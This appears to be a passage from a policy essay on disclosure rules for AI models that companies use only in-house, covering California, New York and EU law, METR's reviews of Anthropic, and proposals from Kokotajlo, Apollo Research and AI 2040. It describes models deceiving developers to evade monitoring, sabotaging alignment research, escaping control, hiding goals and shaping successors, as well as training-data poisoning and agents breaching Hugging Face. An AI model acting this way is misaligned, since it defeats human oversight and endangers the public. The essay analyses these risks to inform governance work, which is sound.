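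A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

The public sees the framework but not the summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law. Late changes to the bill removed internal-use assessments from what companies had to publish and made them confidential, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025). Other officials might not see the summaries either. The act lets the office forward incident reports and employees' complaints to the governor, legislators and federal agencies, but that passage doesn't mention the internal-use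 summaries.

Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year count as large, so Safe Superintelligence, which has no product, would be exempt from sending these summaries. It would still have to report serious incidents if it trained a large enough model.

### New York

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of California's law, including the definition of "deploy", the revenue threshold and the quarterly summaries.

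The differences in New York's law mostly give the regulator more power. Developers need approval from a new office in the Department of Financial Services to use any other reporting schedule, and the office may share the summaries with other government bodies. Large developers must register every two years, and the office will publish a list of them. The office can also consider additional reporting requirements when it writes its rules, so New York might require more information about internal models without passing another law.

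### The European Union

Kwon and Casper set out the legal reasoning on whether the EU AI Act covers a model that its developer uses only in-house. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service, including "for own use", but its rules for general-purpose models apply to models that a company places on the market. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An internal research agent is very likely a system in this sense, because it has tools, permissions and access to company code.

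The recital also exempts models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product, except that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The Act also exempts systems made solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up work on a commercial model shouldn't qualify.

No court has confirmed this reading. The Act applies when a system is put into service in the EU, so a company whose American staff used a model only on American servers could argue that it had put nothing into service in the EU.

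The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, requires them to assess risks throughout a model's life. But the detailed report on a model's capabilities and test results is due only when the company places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper therefore expect European officials to receive little more than a high-level framework for internal-only models. However, if regulators accepted the argument from Recital 97, the detailed report should be due for those models too.

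The main duties compare as follows.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025 |
| What triggers a report on internal use | The developer's own assessment of catastrophic risk | The same | Probably putting a system into service in the EU, even for the company's own use |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |
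| Regular reports | Summary every three months, or on the company's own reasonable schedule | Summary every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | High-level framework; detailed report when the model goes on the market |
| Serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
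| What the public sees | Framework; anonymised yearly incident report from 2027 | Framework; list of developers; yearly incident report from 2028 | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |

### OpenBrain under these laws

OpenBrain is based in San Francisco. In January 2027, its safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to escape and survive on its own. Evading a developer's control is one of the dangers in California's definition, so OpenBrain would very likely have to mention this finding in its next summary. If that summary were due at the end of March, officials would read about Agent-2 when OpenBrain already had Agent-3. By June, with a multiplier of 10, OpenBrain would make two and a half years of ordinary algorithmic progress in the three months between summaries.

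The summary might also be uninformative. Neither state requires it to include test scores, the number of copies running or the share of research those copies do. Kwon and Casper point out that officials get no underlying data and have no independent way to check what the company writes. The companies also decide which changes to a model are important enough to disclose. A company could assess a model in January, retrain it a little every day in February, and have a very different model by March without making any single change it considered important.

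Both states require companies to review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" in-house, but neither defines the word. A company can gradually expand its use of a model from a few researchers' experiments to most of its coding, with no clear point at which extensive use began.

The incident rules would matter more in September, when OpenBrain finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging alignment research. In both states, critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

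California gives the company 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it, and because the evidence isn't conclusive, the company could argue that it hasn't discovered one yet. New York gives it 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. A memo from its own researchers would be hard to dismiss, so New York officials might learn about Agent-4 weeks before the *New York Times* does. New York's law applies only if the model operates at least partly in the state.

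California also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The provision doesn't mention journalists, so it wouldn't cover the whistleblower in *AI 2027*. New York's act has no equivalent protection.

Smaller accidents may fall outside the state rules. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they apparently injured nobody, and no public estimate put the damage near $1 billion. The agents were also taking a hacking test. On a plain reading of California's rules, the breach probably wasn't a critical safety incident, even though one of the models was an unannounced internal prototype. Europe's Code is broader and covers serious cybersecurity breaches even by models that a company never releases.

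The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. New York can charge up to $3 million for repeat violations. The fines alone would not deter a company that believed secrecy gave it a lead worth billions, though such a company might worry about the scandal or losing government contracts.

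Federal law adds no general duty to report on internal models. A Senate bill from September 2025 would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights, but officials would first have to know whom to ask. The bill's ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only once a model left the developer's custody. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. If such challenges succeeded against California and New York, the United States would have no replacement for the three-monthly summaries.

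### What government testers see

Voluntary testing gives officials direct access to models, which a summary can't provide. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic to get access to their major new models before and after public release. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the British government told Parliament in July 2026 that its own AI institute was getting access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment.

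Both arrangements are built around release, so testers see some models while they are still internal, but only because the company plans to launch them. Neither government has announced a right to test a model before the company's own staff start using it, or to test one the company never intends to sell. Anthropic's own staff did the review of Claude Mythos Preview before its internal use. OpenBrain's definition of deployment would therefore fit easily into today's voluntary system.

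Even testers with good access to a model may not learn how risky its internal use is. If they only send it questions through an ordinary interface, they don't see what the model can do with a company's code, credentials and training systems. eWeek notes that any British law would have to settle whether tests cover only the base model or the full agent with its tools and permissions.

After an "unsanctioned incident" during cyber testing on 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute warned that capable agents in internal research settings may cause harm, as may people misusing public models (Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). British legislation doesn't look imminent. Business Quarter reported in December that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill (*Britain prioritises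 international agreement on AI regulation*).

Private evaluators seem to have seen more of companies' internal models and systems than governments have. Charnock and colleagues report that METR examined the strongest in-house models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to compare the risks of internal deployment. A METR researcher also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities that an official reading a summary of those systems would have had little chance of finding.

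### What METR could see and publish

METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows how much outside review depends on the terms of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) assessed the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their makers' intentions. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it removed nothing, and the researchers changed none of their conclusions.

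Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The low estimate is therefore a poor guide to later models, since the main reason for it disappears as models improve.

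Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, even if every sentence in the report was true. Officials who receive a company's summary could easily make the same mistake.

The *Risk Report* (2026) covers Model 2, which at the time was available only inside Anthropic and was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. It also describes the company's review before internal deployment. This is far more than any law requires a company to publish about an unreleased model. But the report covers models as of 15 July, and METR's review of it appeared more than three months after that date. At METR's later estimate of Anthropic's speed, that gap equals about six months of progress at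 the normal pace.

Anthropic had agreed to broader access. In October it gave six METR staff almost the same use of its internal tools and systems as its own risk team, provided them with company computers and desks, and kept no veto over METR's published risk analysis, as 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. METR also had the right to disclose when Anthropic redacted something and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

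METR used that right in its November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. It listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. The public still couldn't check METR's reasoning.

A regulator could improve on this without publishing anything more. California already requires companies that redact a published safety document to keep the full version for five years. If officials could read those versions, or talk to evaluators under a duty of confidentiality, they could check evidence that the public can't see. METR has no legal authority, and a company can end a voluntary arrangement whenever it wants.

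### Proposals for fuller disclosure

Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report on their internal models in four categories.

| Category | What a company would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How its internal models differ from its public ones, their scores on tests of AI research skill, and their share of the computing power it spends running models in-house |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews |
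| Safety measures | What monitoring and controls it uses, and whether it has tested if a model can fool them |
| Governance | Who has access, which uses it forbids, and how it responds to worrying behaviour |

Companies would report whenever their internal use changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. The public would get a general account, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the sensitive details. If a company can't do all of this, Charnock and colleagues would have it answer four questions first: which behaviours it monitors and how it would respond to them, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models, what safeguards it has, and how much of its training process people review.

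The question about differing abilities would be the most useful for testing the scenarios. An honest answer every three months would give officials a rough measure of the release gap, which outsiders now piece together from announcements and accidents. The short list leaves out the share of computing power, even though a sudden rise in that share would be one of the clearest signs that a company was shifting its best model to research. Charnock and colleagues worry that publishing the share could make rivals speed up, so it probably belongs in a confidential report.

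Companies have other reasonable objections. Details about monitoring could help an attacker or a misaligned model avoid it. Descriptions of how a company uses its models could reveal its research methods. A duty to publish bad findings might discourage a company from looking for them. Confidential reports reduce the first two problems. They help less with the third, because a company may fear the regulator as much as the public.

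The reports could also be wrong. Charnock and colleagues admit that a company could understate its risks if no outsider can check them. They think it has little incentive to, because a written record could later be used against it. This seems too optimistic for a company in OpenBrain's position. If it expected to have superintelligence within a year, it might not worry much about an investigation two years later.

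Kwon and Casper suggest that regulators ask for the underlying test data, require companies to keep logs that auditors can inspect, or visit in person. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data. Drug companies have to submit trial plans before they start testing. Regulators in both industries protect trade secrets, so secrecy isn't a decisive argument against inspection. But AI regulators would need to hire people who understand what they are inspecting, and AI companies pay such people very well.

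### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, though he opposes a general pause. That November, he outlined legislation for frontier companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

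The waiting period would be the biggest change to the rules on internal models. Under current American law, a company can start using a model for research and summarise the risks for the state up to three months later. Amodei's rule would give evaluators time to examine the model before the company used it, and much longer than the 24-hour review that missed Mythos Preview's worst behaviour. Evaluators would still have to imitate real work, since some faults might appear only when the model was doing it.

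How far a 90-day wait would set a company back depends on how much the new model would help. If the model would raise the company's overall speed from 2 to 2.5 times normal, the company would lose a month and a half of normal progress. The loss would be much larger in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain gets Agent-3 in March 2027 and its multiplier on algorithmic progress rises from 4 to 10 by June. If OpenBrain had to keep working with Agent-2 at a multiplier of about 3, it would make nine months of ordinary progress in those three months instead of somewhere between 12 and 30. An American rule wouldn't bind Chinese developers, so OpenBrain would object that the wait helped DeepCent.

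The rule's effect would depend on what counts as "much stronger". A company that updates its model every day, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2, could argue that no single update was large enough to start the time limit. A workable rule would have to compare the model with the last version evaluators examined, not with the previous day's.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself (*AI leaders beg*). The suspicion is reasonable. Anthropic already has evaluators in its offices, so that requirement would be easier for it to meet than for a competitor starting from nothing. A waiting period that applied to every company could also protect whichever one was ahead when it began. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's September call, and an agreement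 among leading companies to slow down can closely resemble a cartel.

But the waiting rule would fall mainly on companies with much stronger models, namely Anthropic and its closest rivals. A small company that builds on other companies' models would not have to wait. Anthropic has also told investors that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, which the rule would slow down. The charge would be more convincing if companies could choose their own evaluators, define "much stronger" themselves and decide what the government could read, since those details would largely determine whether the law restrained Anthropic or protected it.

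## Does it matter if the public and most officials do not know?

California's quarterly summaries and Amodei's resident evaluators would each inform a few outsiders about a company's best model. Whether that is enough depends on what mistakes the people who know might make, and on what everyone else could do with the same information.

### Kokotajlo's argument against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo argued in an April 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project that a company training AGI in secret would put everyone at risk, even if its leaders meant well.

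Secrecy limits who can check the system. Only a few teams would have access, so a few dozen people would have to both make the AI trustworthy and judge whether they had succeeded.

A similarly small group would act on their reports. Kokotajlo expects it to consist of the company's leaders and some members of the executive branch. They would have to decide, for example, whether the AI may lie for a good cause, whom it should obey if the company and the government disagree, and whether to accept a weaker, costlier design whose reasoning people can follow. During the Manhattan Project, some physicists feared that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, but after calculations and debate they concluded that it wouldn't. Kokotajlo expects AI developers to face equally serious questions and to have fewer calculations that could settle them.

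The company would tell the president partly to protect itself, because a president who first heard about the project from a whistleblower might shut it down. A president who already knew might instead see the whistleblower as a traitor. The White House would bring in few outside experts because any of them could leak.

Kokotajlo thinks this group would most likely believe their AI has the right goals when it doesn't. Developers can fix faults they can see, but some faults could lead an AI to hide them. Such a fault could be catastrophic once the company has given the AI wide access to its systems.

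If the AI did work as intended, the group would have enormous power. It could use the AI to take over the government, or be tempted into something less drastic. For example, leaders who had taken reckless risks might fear a trial and ask the AI how to avoid one.

The point about expertise is well supported, since a single METR researcher found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. The claim that failure is the most likely outcome has less support. Kokotajlo gives rough probabilities for different kinds of failure, but the probabilities add up to only 95% and their labels don't match his own list. His argument doesn't depend on that claim, though, because even a 10% chance of a hidden fault would justify having more than a few dozen people look for it.

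A reader of the AI Futures Project essay doubted that openness would spread power, arguing that whoever chooses the AI's goals has the power. In the reader's view, telling the president would only move that power from the company to the White House. Telling the public might not help either, because no existing process can turn a whole population's wishes into goals for an AI. Kokotajlo partly concedes this, since he expects the same small group to make the decisions even under his proposals. Informed outsiders can vote, sue or press for new laws, but these take time, so publicity is more likely to catch mistakes than to spread power.

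### Losing control of the AI, or of the company

Stix and colleagues, writing for the AI safety group Apollo Research, describe two ways in which unsupervised internal use could harm society. In one, a company hands more and more of its research to an AI that secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The AI's early work is useful, so the company gives it more resources and checks it less. By the time anyone notices, the AI may have shaped its successors and become very hard to remove.

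In the other scenario, the AI does what its owners want, and the danger comes from the owners. A company could go through an intelligence explosion on chips it already has, then compete in almost any industry with AI workers it can copy freely and train not to strike. The company might gain political power by accident, as governments came to depend on its advice. Or a few people inside it might attempt a coup, which normally takes many conspirators but could take far fewer if AI systems did most of the work.

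Both scenarios would leave governments less prepared. Officials have been able to plan for AI because public models improved visibly and fairly steadily. Stix and colleagues give an example in which algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, and AI help raises this to nine times. The company then makes a year of ordinary progress in six months. Stix and colleagues call this tripling the rate of progress, but the rate only doubles. Tripling it would make algorithms 27 times as efficient in a year, and a year of ordinary progress would take four months. The example is not extreme, since METR's estimate for Anthropic implies progress at about 2.6 times the ordinary rate.

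Defenders can lose a lot of preparation time if they learn about a new model late. Suppose a company develops a model with hacking skills that hospitals need 12 months to protect themselves against, and criminals get a similar model nine months after the company does. If the company warns the hospitals immediately, they are exposed for three months, but if they find out only when the model goes on sale six months later, they are exposed for nine.

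The coup is the most speculative part of this account. It also reveals a weakness in one proposed remedy, having companies send details of their internal models to cleared staff and relevant government agencies. Such reports could stop a company acting alone but would do little if the president's circle were involved, as Kokotajlo expects. Executive Order 14409 has a similar limit. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, the order has a small group of national security officials build a classified process for assessing models' hacking abilities. Congress, the courts and the public would need some information of their own.

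### Theft and sabotage

Acharya and Delaney are more worried about foreign governments. A country that waits for a public release before stealing a model gets one that is already months old, so it has to steal an internal model to reach the frontier. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* likewise calls this theft the real risk to American interests.

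AI companies were not well protected against attackers when Acharya and Delaney wrote in August 2025. The research organisation RAND rates AI security on a scale from 1, which deters hobbyists, to 5, which should stop the world's best attackers. Google put its Gemini 2.5 model at level 2. In July 2025, a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. In their longer report, *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney judge that the industry's security is probably too weak to stop attackers such as foreign states.

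An intruder could tamper with a model instead of stealing it. Acharya and Delaney cite a 2023 study in which researchers manipulated a model's output by adding as few as 100 corrupted examples to its training data. If a company used a compromised model to build the next one, the damage could spread to every later model.

These are good reasons to guard a model's weights, but not to hide the model's existence. Secrecy could make a theft worse, because the banks and power companies that a foreign government might attack with the stolen model wouldn't know what it could do. Acharya and Delaney want companies to tell the US government about their best internal models and their security plans, and the government to share what it knows about attackers. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests starting to share information before training begins,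 so that national cyber agencies can help prevent spying and sabotage.

### The case for saying little

A company that withholds a powerful model keeps it from criminals and gives defenders time. Acharya and Delaney call the months before release an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms can use the new model to fix flaws before attackers get anything similar. Silence may also slow competitors down. Stix and colleagues think competition could ease a little if companies stopped sharing their best models, or information about them. Foreign spies could also learn from an announcement what is worth stealing, or the public could take fright and demand hasty laws.

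The risk of misuse is a convincing reason to withhold a model but a weak reason to withhold facts about it. A criminal doesn't gain the ability to break into a corporate network by reading that a model can do it. A company would still have to leave out some details, such as how to exploit an unfixed flaw.

The argument about defenders favours disclosure, since they can't prepare for a model they haven't heard of. Most organisations couldn't use Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but its published results gave them a reason to prepare quickly.

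A more serious drawback of disclosure is that it helps rivals. Once a company learns that an approach works, it can copy the general idea without seeing any code, and its investors may pay for a bigger attempt. The drawback is greatest when one company is far ahead, which is also when outsiders most need to know.

There is little evidence that disclosure would cause panic. Publishing the Mythos Preview results mainly led to a large repair effort and a higher valuation for Anthropic. People might react very differently to a model that could replace most office workers, but that reaction could be reasonable, and secrecy would only postpone it. Acharya and Delaney point out that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl led to regulation so strict that new nuclear construction in the United States stalled for decades. Those accidents turned people against the technology, and a company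 that hides a dangerous model and then has an accident with it could expect a similar backlash.

### Would foreign governments know anyway?

Kokotajlo used to think openness was bad for humanity. He feared it would intensify the race, and that the winner would be someone who neglected safety or used AI to seize power. He also thought the best protection was for good people to build AGI first.

He now believes that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever a company announces, so a real slowdown requires an international agreement. He also thinks that even good people would be tempted to abuse so much power. He expects the Chinese government to find out anyway, and notes that the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

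That last reply is only partly convincing. One famous leak doesn't prove that secret projects usually leak, since we hear less about the ones that stay secret. Spies may bring back fragments that their leaders don't believe, whereas a company's own announcement is hard to dismiss. And the reply applies only to governments with excellent spies. Competing American companies probably know much less about each other, and they could use a published method immediately.

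The case for disclosure is much stronger for test scores and safety arguments. Kokotajlo says that publishing these would mostly give China information it already has or that wouldn't help it go faster. If he is right, secrecy mainly withholds them from people in the company's own country.

### Telling people about a model without selling it

A company can publish some kinds of information and protect others. Kokotajlo says he once thought about openness too simply, as a range from free weights and code to total secrecy.

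| What a company could share | What outsiders could do with it | What rivals or attackers could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores for its best internal model | Prepare for similar models elsewhere | Knowledge of what is possible |
| Its safety case | Look for errors in the company's reasoning | Little, unless it describes defences in detail |
| Monitored access for approved researchers | Test the model themselves | A chance to distil it or steal an account |
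| Training methods and code | Check how the company shaped the model | Much of the company's research lead |
| Weights | Run and change the model freely | The model itself |

Kokotajlo wants companies to share the first three. They would post their best internal scores and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model they still use internally. They would publish an up-to-date safety case, invite comments on it, and let employees criticise it publicly without approval. He also wants chief executives to promise not to train AGI in secret, even if they find that they could.

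He estimates that all this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the safety problem. That is plausible by headcount, since 10,000 researchers are more than 300 times as many as a team of 30, though most would probably work on it only part-time. They would also add some risk. At the earlier example's rate of one serious attacker per 100,000 people, there is about a 10% chance that the group includes one, and foreign spies would try harder than most people to join it.

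### How AI 2040 would publish the research

*AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, takes openness much further. It describes what Kokotajlo and five co-authors think should happen, rather than what they expect. In their "Plan A", the United States and China agree to slow AI development together, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Each country inspects the other's data centres, and companies disclose "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo put it in Axios' *First look*.

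Under the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, companies would handle customers' requests in one set of data centres and do all training and experiments in another. The research centres would keep the weights and other sensitive data in a locked database that no person could read. A second database would hold the code, the prompts and the AIs' written reasoning. Anyone could request material from it, and whatever left the building would go into a free public record. Members of the public could also rent chips in the research centres and run experiments on unfinished models, with the same access as the companies' own researchers.

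The plan limits outgoing data to about one megabyte per second to protect the weights. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says that stealing a model at that rate would take decades. The actual time depends on the model's size and how much of the connection the thief can use. A thief with the whole connection could copy a trillion bytes in under 12 days, so the limit alone would protect a model for decades only if its weights were hundreds of times larger than that. Inspectors would also have to notice the theft in the public record.

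Outside experts could then judge a company's safety claims for themselves, and regulators would not have to rely on the staff of the companies they regulate. A company would find it harder to train a hidden agenda into its models, because the training would leave a public record. It would also have less reason to try risky new methods, since its competitors would get them immediately.

The drawback of full publication is that research methods spread. The plan's rough guess is that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak, compared with 47% if researchers worked inside a secure site and released only edited reports, and 14% if they could neither leave nor communicate with anyone outside. If so, full publication adds only 20 percentage points to what would leak through researchers' memories. But the estimates don't cover how quickly the methods would leak, and a two-year delay could matter more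 than the final percentage.

Plan A also treats publishing research and selling a model as separate decisions. Customers keep access to frontier models, because people learn more from using a model than from reading its test results. But these models are meant to be bad at AI research, according to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique from the same month. People could therefore learn how a research model works, and even test it in a guarded building, but not buy it.

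### Criticism of Plan A

One reader of the AI Futures Project announcement feared that researchers would publish an algorithm that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader wanted to restrict such knowledge to people with security clearance, as governments do with nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo answered that limits on speech would make the public worse at judging the risks, though he was open to a stricter version. The worry is reasonable, because Plan A assumes that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and whoever had those chips could use any published method.

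Companies and governments may refuse total research transparency. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post by a METR employee, supports the idea but calls it "a very tall order", because companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead. The post also describes the frustrations of the present system, in which METR had to justify its questions in advance and couldn't just ask a company to describe its training. The employee's friend compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

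In *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project accepts that full publication would dramatically cut AI companies' profits. One of its members added in the comments that the rest of the plan could work with less openness.

Even if everyone can see the research, someone still has to decide what to allow. In one episode of *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese leaders threaten and shout at each other before agreeing to ban a new technique. The July critique objects that a deal needs rules for settling such disputes. Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still improve on the present situation, and invited better suggestions. Séb Krier, another critic, complained of a "cadre of elites" deciding which research to permit (quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*). The AI Futures Project answered that the public would at least see the evidence behind each ban.

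The same data centres could also help governments spy on people. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that serving customers is different from research and that companies wouldn't have to publish it. But by the critique's figures, the plan caps fully private use at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide and allows up to 100 billion without that privacy. If both limits were reached, about one chip in a million would come with a guarantee that nobody kept a customer's conversations. Kokotajlo replied that a much larger private share would also be fine.

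The critic did like a smaller proposal in *AI 2040* to limit how far a company's internal models can get ahead of its public ones, which needs no treaty with China. But a strict limit could conflict with safety. In April 2026, it might have forced Anthropic either to sell Mythos Preview before its safeguards were ready or to stop its own staff from using it. Anthropic could publish the model's test results without doing either.
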